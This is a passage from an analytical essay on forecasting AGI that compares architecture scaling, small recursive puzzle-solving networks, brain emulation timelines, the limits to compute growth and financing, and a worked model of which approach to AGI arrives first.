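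If they are right, cutting the constant in front of the compute term by 10% has the same effect as multiplying compute by (1/0.9)⁶, or nearly 1.9. Hybrids and better Transformers deliver gains of about that size.

Liu and Gore found that the theory fitted several families of Transformers well. But it predicts an exponent of 0.167, while the fits by Merrill and colleagues imply 0.10 to 0.115. This gap is a reason to be careful about calling the exponents fixed. It doesn't refute the theory, because the estimates depend on what each team assumes about the irreducible loss, and the theory is meant for large, well-trained models.

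Even if they are fixed, the limit might come from the training method. Transformers, xLSTM models and hybrids all learn by gradient descent to predict the next token, nearly always from similar text, and all end with a softmax. In the hybrids, the new layer replaces only the part that carries information between tokens and leaves the rest of the network much the same. Similar results from such similar systems would be weak evidence of what a more different approach could achieve.

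Different architectures may scale similarly because they learn from the same kind of text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the scaling exponents from measurable properties of language and suggests that a broad class of architectures may share them. It also raises the possibility that an undiscovered class of architectures and learning algorithms could learn faster from the same data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) puts more emphasis on training. It suggests that small models often fail because gradient descent doesn't find a good solution, even though one exists. If models of each size were trained with the best possible method, the power law might disappear.

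In some fields, architecture clearly does change the scaling exponent. One example is neural force fields, which are networks that predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and a designer can build this symmetry into the network or let the network learn it from examples. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) finds better scaling exponents in networks that represent the symmetry more fully. This goes against a strong reading of the bitter lesson, because the built-in knowledge helps more as compute grows. But physics supplies an exact rule to build in, and nobody knows of an equally exact rule for language. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of language models in which the ranking of architectures changed under matched training.

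Researchers could tell these explanations apart by keeping the architecture and changing the training method, but they have done this only in small ways. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a newer optimiser, Muon, improved compute efficiency by 40% at every scale tested, but Muon is still a form of gradient descent.

The comparisons cover only networks that learn to predict text by gradient descent. In these networks, changing how information moves between tokens has recently improved efficiency by less than a factor of two or so. This is good evidence that another hybrid won't greatly change the race to AGI, but hardly any evidence against the thousandfold saving Byrnes proposes, which would come from a different learning algorithm. The comparisons don't test LeCun's proposal either, because a system that learns mainly from video and predicts abstract features has no text loss to compare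 with a Transformer's. Researchers would have to compare the two on tasks that both can attempt.

### Small networks and the ARC puzzles

In 2025, two very small networks seemed to show that design could replace an enormous amount of compute. They solved puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of tests meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

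*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters, beating many commercial language models. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) then did better with a simpler design and 1/25,000 as many parameters as GPT-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, lists TRM with 7 million parameters and scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

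Both networks reuse the same parameters repeatedly. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times based on the puzzle, the draft and the current notes, then uses the updated notes to revise the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. A conventional network would need many more layers, and so more parameters, to perform as many steps. The design therefore saves parameters partly by doing more computation with each one.

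*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* attributes HRM's performance to a hierarchy of separate fast and slow networks. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that, according to later analyses, most of the benefit may come from repeating the computation and little from the hierarchy. TRM supports this, since it replaced the two networks with one and scored higher.

TRM's score also depended partly on its training data, which its developers expanded heavily with altered copies of puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines how much of the score reflects general reasoning and how much comes from assumptions suited to this dataset and from extra computation at test time. The distinction matters because a network trained only on coloured grids can't do the thousands of other tasks, such as writing an email, that a language model with a lower puzzle score could do.

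The best large general models were already ahead of both networks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified a score of about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 for a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. By July 2026 it had also verified 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On this test, clever design got a respectable score from a network with very few parameters, but neither network overtook the best models from companies with far more compute. Those models differ from the small networks in many ways besides compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

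Repetition has had some success outside puzzles. Chen and colleagues describe HRM-Text, a recursive language model with a billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train. It is competitive on reasoning tests with open models two to seven times its size. But its developers trained it on questions paired with answers instead of ordinary text, so how much the repetition contributed is unclear. Chen and colleagues also cite a study which found that models that reuse their layers reason about as well as conventional models of the same depth but are much worse at memorising facts.

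Reusing layers also helps when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over only 100 million tokens. Larger models soon began to memorise the text, while models that repeated their layers did so later. With more repetitions, they matched the best loss of a conventional model using 2.2 times less compute. When fresh text was plentiful, giving every layer its own parameters worked better. If developers run short of good text before they run short of chips, designs like this could become more valuable, though they would still be modified Transformers, available to anyone.

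### A simulated date for brain emulation

Brain emulation avoids the search for a learning algorithm by copying a brain that has already learned, but nobody knows how much detail the copy needs. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a scale of possible levels of detail in a 2008 roadmap. A coarse emulation would treat neurons and synapses as its basic units, while a very fine one would simulate molecules.

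Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this uncertainty into a distribution of dates. A Monte Carlo model draws each unknown quantity at random, works out the result and repeats this many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios goes through these steps:

1. Choose the level of detail. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, the electrical behaviour of individual neurons, because experts at a workshop had favoured roughly that level. The level sets the computing power required to run the emulation at the speed of a living brain.
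2. Choose a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Choose a future for computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of the historical data. The curve rises quickly and eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing power.
4. Choose a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning a whole brain begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years later on average, with a standard deviation of ten years.
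5. Choose how long neuroscientists need to learn to turn a scan into a working model. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation needs all three technologies, so it arrives with the last of them:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose the hardware is ready in 2050, the scanner in 2045 and the neuroscience in 2070. Emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2070, and making chips a thousand times cheaper would not bring that date forward. If the neuroscience is ready in 2040 instead, cheaper chips do bring emulation forward from 2050, but only to 2045, when the scanner is ready. In Sandberg's model, scanning succeeds in about 2040 on average, however cheap computing becomes.

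The median date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. The chance of arrival before 2040 was 2.4%. Sandberg also tried older computing data compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version with steady exponential growth instead of the S-curve.

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware never good enough | Last to arrive: hardware / scanning / neuroscience |
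|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% / 8% / 35% |
| Nordhaus data, S-curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% / 17% / 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None in principle | Mostly hardware |

The medians include only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. With the main data, the median is 2064, but a fifth of the scenarios never reach emulation, so the overall chance of emulation by that year is about 40%. The Nordhaus data is more pessimistic about computing, yet its median is five years earlier, because the most demanding scenarios never reach emulation and are excluded, leaving those in which emulation is fairly easy. With that data, the overall chance of emulation by 2059 is only about 25%.

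The same thing distorts the last column. If it covers only the successful scenarios, as the medians do, hardware is either the last technology to arrive or a permanent obstacle in about 65% of all scenarios with the main data and 67% with the Nordhaus data. Hardware is therefore a bigger problem for emulation than the Nordhaus row suggests. Sandberg finds emulation unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, roughly the amount needed to simulate the brain's proteins. That is about 10¹⁸ times Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, if one instruction loosely counts as one operation.

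Assuming steady exponential growth gives the latest dates, because a single exponential follows the slower long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. With a steeper exponential, hardware would be ready early, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from scanning and neuroscience, the inputs with the least data.

Sandberg calls the model largely a combination of his own guesses. He considers neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because nobody will know what kind of problem it is until they have solved much of it. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. It leaves out the cost of electricity, though in some scenarios a single emulation would use more than the world generates. However, a project willing to run its emulation slowly could use less hardware and finish sooner.

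The order in which the requirements for brain emulation are met affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for a computer large enough to emulate a person. If neuroscience is last, the field might seem stuck for decades until a sudden breakthrough. By then computers could be so powerful that $1 million pays for many emulations, or for one that thinks much faster than people do. Emulation could then become a serious competitor very quickly, but only if no other approach had reached AGI first.

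### Whether brain-inspired AI would come first

Eth doubts that Sandberg and Bostrom's method of scanning a brain would work. They proposed preserving the brain, slicing it, and imaging the slices with many automated electron microscopes. Separate experiments on living neurons would show how each part behaves, and researchers would refine the model until it was good enough. Eth objects that the microscopes would record the dead brain's structure but not its activity. Magnetic resonance imaging works on living brains but is too coarse, and instruments that record single cells cannot cover a large circuit.

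Much of the brain's processing also happens inside cells or outside the usual connections. Synapses do some processing themselves, about 200 less common chemicals influence how neurons interact, and other brain cells affect the signals. Eth argues that a system this complicated may behave differently in a dish than in a living brain, so he thinks emulation needs nanoscale probes. If he is right, the ten years that Sandberg's model allows for scanning is too short, because the model treats scanning as ordinary engineering that builds on existing instruments. But the brain's complexity doesn't show that a good emulation must reproduce all these effects in detail. An average might be enough for many of them, though nobody knows which ones.

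Neuromorphic AI could be built with less knowledge of the brain than emulation requires. Its developers need to know the principles by which the brain processes information, but where they don't understand a part, they can write a different algorithm that does the same job. They also need less hardware. Much of the research that brings emulation closer would help them too, so a programme that set out to copy a brain might produce neuromorphic AI first. Eth takes this worry from Bostrom, who considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three approaches and was therefore reluctant to promote emulation.

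Brain emulation could arrive before neuromorphic AI, because an emulation team could copy every relevant detail of the brain without learning the principles behind them. Cheap hardware makes this more likely, since it removes one of the neuromorphic approach's advantages. Better brain probes would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, and would help both more than AI that programmers design from scratch.

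Some invented dates help illustrate Eth's reasoning about the effect of probes. Suppose engineered AGI is due in 2035, neuromorphic AGI in 2060 and emulation in 2063. Better probes bring emulation forward by eight years, to 2055, and neuromorphic AGI by four, to 2056. Emulation now arrives before neuromorphic AGI, but engineered AGI still arrives at least twenty years before either. Emulation and neuromorphic AGI depend on much the same science, so they are likely to arrive close together, and a modest change can reverse their order. It takes a much larger change to put either ahead of an approach that doesn't need neuroscience.

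Of the approaches that are neuromorphic in Eth's sense, Byrnes's brain-like AGI is the most likely to change this order. It needs no whole-brain scan and, by his estimate, very little hardware. If he is right, neuromorphic AGI could arrive decades before emulation. If the brain depends heavily on innate wiring and chemical detail, researchers will need much more of the knowledge that emulation requires, and the two dates will be closer together.

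Progress in today's AI could also bring both dates forward. Eth points out that better AI helps with computational neuroscience and the design of nanoscale devices, an effect that Sandberg's model doesn't include. A language model that could do years of neuroscience in a few months would make 2064 look far too late. But such a system would already be close to AGI, so scaled Transformers, or whatever had replaced them by then, would probably have reached AGI before the first emulation ran.

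## How long compute can keep growing

Scaled Transformers depend on fast growth in computing power more than most other approaches to AGI do. Only a small part of that growth comes from better chips. Most comes from companies spending more, and their spending can't keep multiplying every year for long.

### What fivefold growth consists of

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the price-performance of AI chips has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, chips and costs account for these shares of the growth:

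log 1.49 / log 5 = 0.173 / 0.699 ≈ 0.25

log 3.5 / log 5 = 0.544 / 0.699 ≈ 0.78

Better chips therefore explain about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending explains most of the rest. This split is rough, because the compute trend starts in 2020, the chip trend starts in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no period for costs. Epoch's estimates of annual growth also range from fourfold to sixfold for training compute and from 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold for chips, so the share due to chips could be anywhere from a sixth to a little over a third.

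*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch analysis that divides the growth differently, attributing 40% to using more chips, about 33% to longer training runs and about 27% to better chips. Longer runs account for part of the rise in cost because they occupy the same chips for more months. They also have the most obvious limit. A company can extend a run from one month to three, but if a run took three years, the company's chips and methods would be out of date before it had a model to sell.

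If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 1.4 years (1/0.699) to increase tenfold. If spending stops growing and only price-performance improves, it takes about 5.8 years (1/0.173). Keeping up the faster pace requires spending to grow 3.5-fold a year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed five years later by one that costs $525 billion.

The 5.8-year figure applies to a training run with a fixed budget. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year still adds to its stock until it starts retiring old chips, and it can use a larger share of that stock for training. If spending stopped growing, the full effect on the largest models would therefore take some time to appear.

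Outsiders can't tell whether the fivefold trend continued through 2026 because no public estimates of training compute exist for that year's closed frontier models. The largest run in Epoch's data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ho noticed that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The faster rise came from a new use for compute, and developers may not find another each time growth in training compute slows.

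### What makes computation cheaper

Epoch calculates the 1.49-fold improvement by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, after inflation. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Between the first and last quarters, it grew by an average of about 40% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than eight years, so 5.8 years may be optimistic.

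Shrinking transistors continues to increase compute, but manufacturers now work at a scale approaching that of individual atoms. More of the growth therefore has to come from other improvements.

One of them is lower-precision arithmetic. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits. Developers have found ways to train and run models on less exact numbers, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times faster. Epoch sees little or no room to go further. The 1.49-fold figure leaves these gains out, because Epoch multiplies each chip's operations by their bit width. That measured trend therefore wouldn't slow if precision stopped falling, but buyers would lose the extra gain they used to get on top of it.

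Memory and packaging matter because a chip can't multiply numbers faster than it receives them. Manufacturers place stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, next to the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. They mount both on a thin layer of silicon that joins them with short, dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* suggests how much improvements in memory and packaging can add. In a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. That capacity also matters for training, since reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt its tasks many times.

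Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Even if logic dies were free, the components would be only about a seventh cheaper, so a forecast based on transistor costs alone now covers a small part of spending on components.

Specialised chips are the remaining source. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but part of that advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, which a company can do only once. This saving may still raise the average for a few years, because the switch to specialised chips is far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

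Gains from lower numerical precision will probably run out first. Gains from specialisation are also limited, because designers can remove only the parts of a chip that AI doesn't need. Memory and packaging have a less clear limit, but they depend on factories that take years to expand.

### Memory, power and building time

The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Some of this slowdown was inevitable, because companies rushed to buy chips in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

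The supply of AI chips has had more than one bottleneck. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. By late 2025 the tightest limit was perhaps high-bandwidth memory. An executive at Micron, one of its three main makers, called the gap between supply and demand the largest he had seen in 25 years. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value. AI companies therefore can't get much more by outbidding other users, so the makers have to build more capacity. Earlier in the supply chain, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

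Power use grows about as fast as spending on chips. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, but computation per dollar has improved about as fast, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same number of watts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now approach one gigawatt. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected from past growth that the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, some site will reach 9 gigawatts in about mid-2029.

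Announced plans look a little slower than that. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would have the power of about six million H100s by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the larger site that Epoch highlights for that date, should have the power of 3.7 million. Another project could overtake it by then only if construction has already started, because a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build.

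Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that such delays will slow growth by themselves. Their estimates of the time between planning and use are:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
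| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Edelman and Ho think investors will pay for one step at a time, waiting to see what the resulting models earn before funding the next, because nobody knows what the returns will be. Every delay then pushes back all later steps. If investors instead committed all the money at the start, a long lead time would delay growth without slowing it. By Edelman and Ho's reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035, rather than in about 2030 as the trend suggests.

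The argument is weaker if investors don't wait. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the effect on lead times could be half as large as they estimate. OpenAI hasn't slowed down so far. Edelman and Ho projected that its compute spending would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

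### Who pays

The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* describes an Epoch analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can keep spending past that point, but they need outside money. FactSet (2026) expected the five to spend more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year and found that they were increasingly turning to debt, new shares and leases.

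Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion of this to buy Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that debt. Investors asked for 8.5% interest on the part without Broadcom's support and 5.75% on most of the rest. Google gives similar support to $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres.

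Epoch concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for a deal of this size. The partners behind the chip deal hope to support more than 20 gigawatts of such projects by 2028, which would take roughly $700 billion in debt at the first deal's price. Much of the security for that debt would be promises from suppliers whose own profits depend on AI, so a fall in demand could hurt the borrowers and their guarantors together.

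The Information reports that executives at companies that rent out AI chips took the opposite view on a panel, saying that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a projection that meeting demand would require nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. The executives would benefit from easier financing. Their companies may also find it harder to borrow than one with Google's support, so the two views could each be true of different borrowers.

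### How much a slowdown would delay

One study models directly what slower growth in compute would do to AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They write the horizon as a function of effective compute,

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve only through experiments:

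dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures the returns to more experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's compute, algorithms settle into growing λ/β times as fast as compute does. Then

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates, which implies that γ was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if the horizon has been doubling every 7 months, eight more doublings would take 4 years and 8 months at that rate, and 9 years and 4 months at half that rate.

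Models within the Llama 3.1 family share one set of algorithms, as do those within Qwen 2.5, so comparing different sizes within each family tests whether γ is constant. The horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, over about four orders of magnitude, with γ around 0.45. At that value, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The fivefold increase estimated in a forum post reflected better algorithms as well as more compute.

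They then applied OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens before 2028, while compute is still growing fast. Larger models also gained slightly less from extra compute than the straight-line trend implies. Accounting for this increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

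The study assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on fixed hardware. Whether they could do so is one of the most disputed questions in this area. Human researchers matter much less to the result. When Whitfill and colleagues add them to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

A bigger problem is that horizons no longer follow the steady trend. METR's later measurements show them doubling roughly every three to four months since 2024, and there is no sign that compute growth sped up to match. The relation between the two growth rates must have changed, at least for a while. The study's dates are therefore probably too late, but its argument that a slowdown delays the hardest milestones most doesn't depend on them.

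### Slowing from 2027 or growth to 2030

Edelman and Ho expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for only one or two years after 2025, which puts the slowdown at about 2027. Companies could sustain that growth until then by moving chips from experiments to training, since training took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, expects scaling to slow after about 2028, because by then a leading site would draw 5 gigawatts and cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing equipment.

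On the other side, according to Epoch's trends page, growth in compute, cost and power appears set to continue through 2030. An earlier Epoch analysis found this physically possible if investors were willing to pay. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, almost exactly on that path. But this is much slower than the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute, so growth in training runs can slow even if total supply grows as optimists expect.

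The frontier has grown faster than the total because a few companies have taken a rising share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's had tripled. If the two companies start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will reach that share in about three years, near the end of 2028. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry.

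To keep compute at the frontier growing fourfold a year from then on, the whole industry's compute would have to grow just as fast. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the industry's spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch suggests that capital spending on AI might be $1 trillion in 2027, or roughly 1% of world output. Two more years of 2.7-fold growth would take it to about $7 trillion. Growth would require that spending even if electricity and memory were unlimited, and physical limits could slow it sooner.

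Spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. By early 2026 the AI boom had raised investment in computing infrastructure to 1.4% of GDP. Epoch argues that AI could escape the earlier pattern because it may replace workers, whose pay makes up about 60% of US GDP, and businesses would then have reason to spend on compute what they now spend on wages. That money would fund many more years of growth, but only if AI can already do much of people's paid work. Fivefold growth well into the 2030s is therefore hard to assume when forecasting AGI, because funding it probably requires something close to AGI.

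## How to forecast which approach arrives first

A slowdown in compute would delay some approaches to AGI more than others. Working out which one gains from it takes a date for each approach, not a single date for AGI. In the simplest model, an approach has two requirements. S is the date by which somebody has the knowledge the approach needs, and H is the date by which a project can afford enough effective compute to use that knowledge. The approach arrives once both are in place:

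T = max(S, H)

AGI itself arrives on the earliest T of any approach. (Sandberg's emulation forecast has the same form, with scanning as a third requirement.)

### Hardware-limited and software-limited arrival

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Sandberg examine what follows if S comes before H or after it. They start from an argument made by Moravec and others that computing power greater than the brain's will be cheap within several decades. Somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, according to this argument, so human-level AI should arrive before 2060. Its proponents estimate H from hardware trends and assume that S can't be much more than twenty years later.

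Sandberg doubts that assumption in his blog summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suggests that progress in AI depends on a series of rare inventions, each of which requires the results of earlier experiments. If so, 10,000 people probably can't do in one year what 1,000 people could do in ten.

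If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will use about as much computing power as a project can afford. Little will be left to run more copies, so further progress will be roughly as fast as hardware growth. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving until the software is ready, as it would if neuroscience held up brain emulation. Suppose the software arrives 15 years after the hardware was ready, and computation per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year in the meantime. The money that would have run one copy at the start of that period would run about 150 by the end. Shulman and Sandberg call this surplus a hardware overhang. They conclude that an early arrival would be fairly gradual and a late one sudden, and Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual one.

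The conclusion about late arrivals still looks right, but the one about early arrivals has weakened since 2010, because today's systems take far more computation to train than to run. Suppose a company spends 100 days training the first AGI on 10²⁷ FLOP. Its cluster then runs at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the same cluster can run about 100,000 copies as soon as training ends. AGI could therefore be limited by hardware until it arrives and still come with a large overhang.

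### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Approach A is the current method on a larger scale. Its developers know what to do, but they need 10⁶ times as much effective compute as they have. Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A therefore arrives after

log 10⁶ / log 15 = 6 / 1.176 ≈ 5.1 years

Approach B would run on the computers people already own, but it needs an insight that nobody has had. Researchers find it at a constant rate of 3% a year. The chance that they still haven't found it after t years is e^(−0.03t), so the chance that B comes first is

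1 − e^(−0.03 × 5.1) ≈ 14%

If compute grows only twofold a year and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, effective compute triples each year, A takes 12.6 years, and B's chance of coming first rises to 31%. B's chance rises because researchers have seven and a half more years to look for the insight, even though they are no better at finding it.

B arrives first about one time in seven even when compute grows fast, because a constant yearly chance of arrival puts some of the probability in the early years. A forecaster who compared only median dates would miss this, since B's median arrival is 23 years away in both cases, long after A's. It would also make no difference if B needed somewhat more compute than people have today, as long as they got it before A arrived.

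### Changing one assumption at a time

Several of the example's assumptions are questionable given the rest of the evidence. Each row below changes one part of the example, again with invented numbers.

| Change to the example | A arrives after | Chance that B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| B's yearly rate doubles with each tenfold rise in compute; fast growth | 5.1 years | 49% |
| The same, with slow growth | 12.6 years | 84% |
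| Compute slows to 2×, algorithms still improve 3× | 7.7 years | 21% |
| Compute slows to 2×, algorithmic gains depend entirely on scale | 11.8 years | 30% |
| AI doubles the pace of A's algorithmic progress | 3.6 years | 10% |
| AI also doubles B's rate | 3.6 years | 20% |
| A has a one-in-five chance of never working | 5.1 years or never | 31% |

People who think more compute leads to new ideas would reject the constant 3% rate before any other assumption. If the rate doubles with each tenfold rise in compute, B becomes almost as likely to win as A. A slowdown in compute growth then makes the insight less likely by any given date, and the chance that somebody has found it after 5.1 years falls from 49% to 24%. But the slowdown delays A even more, so B's chance of winning rises to 84%. A needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and slower growth means researchers spend more years at each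 level of compute before reaching that amount, which gives them more time to find the insight.

So someone can believe that compute drives discovery and still expect slower compute growth to favour new architectures. The size of the effect is a guess, and a fairly aggressive one, since it implies that researchers are finding B at a rate of 36% a year by the time A arrives in the fast case. B's rate would also depend on research labour, the other input to software progress in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

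Scale dependence matters because the example treats growth in compute and progress in algorithms as separate trends. Suppose the threefold gain comes entirely from running existing methods on a larger scale. If compute grows fivefold when algorithms improve threefold, the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.68 (log 3 / log 5). When growth in compute falls to twofold, algorithmic progress falls to 1.6-fold even with the same research effort, which is close to the 1.5-fold in the original slow case. If compute stops growing altogether, A would still reach its requirement in 12.6 years with independent algorithmic progress, but never with scale-dependent progress. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most of the measured gain depends on scale is therefore a reason not to extrapolate the two trends separately, although they measured that gain relative to an LSTM.

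### When A's systems do the research

A's own systems may also affect which approach arrives first by doing research. The most detailed evidence that they already speed up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation that drew on internal performance, compute and staffing data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

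The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

METR's measurement, even if right, is of how fast Anthropic is improving an existing line of models. In the example, that means faster progress for A, which cuts B's chance to 10%. B benefits only if the same systems are also good at finding replacements for themselves. They may not be, because small changes to a Transformer are easy to score, whereas a new learning method could look worse at first. And if A's systems find B only after they have become AGI, A will still have arrived first, even if B turns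 out to be the more important technology.

### When the requirement is a guess

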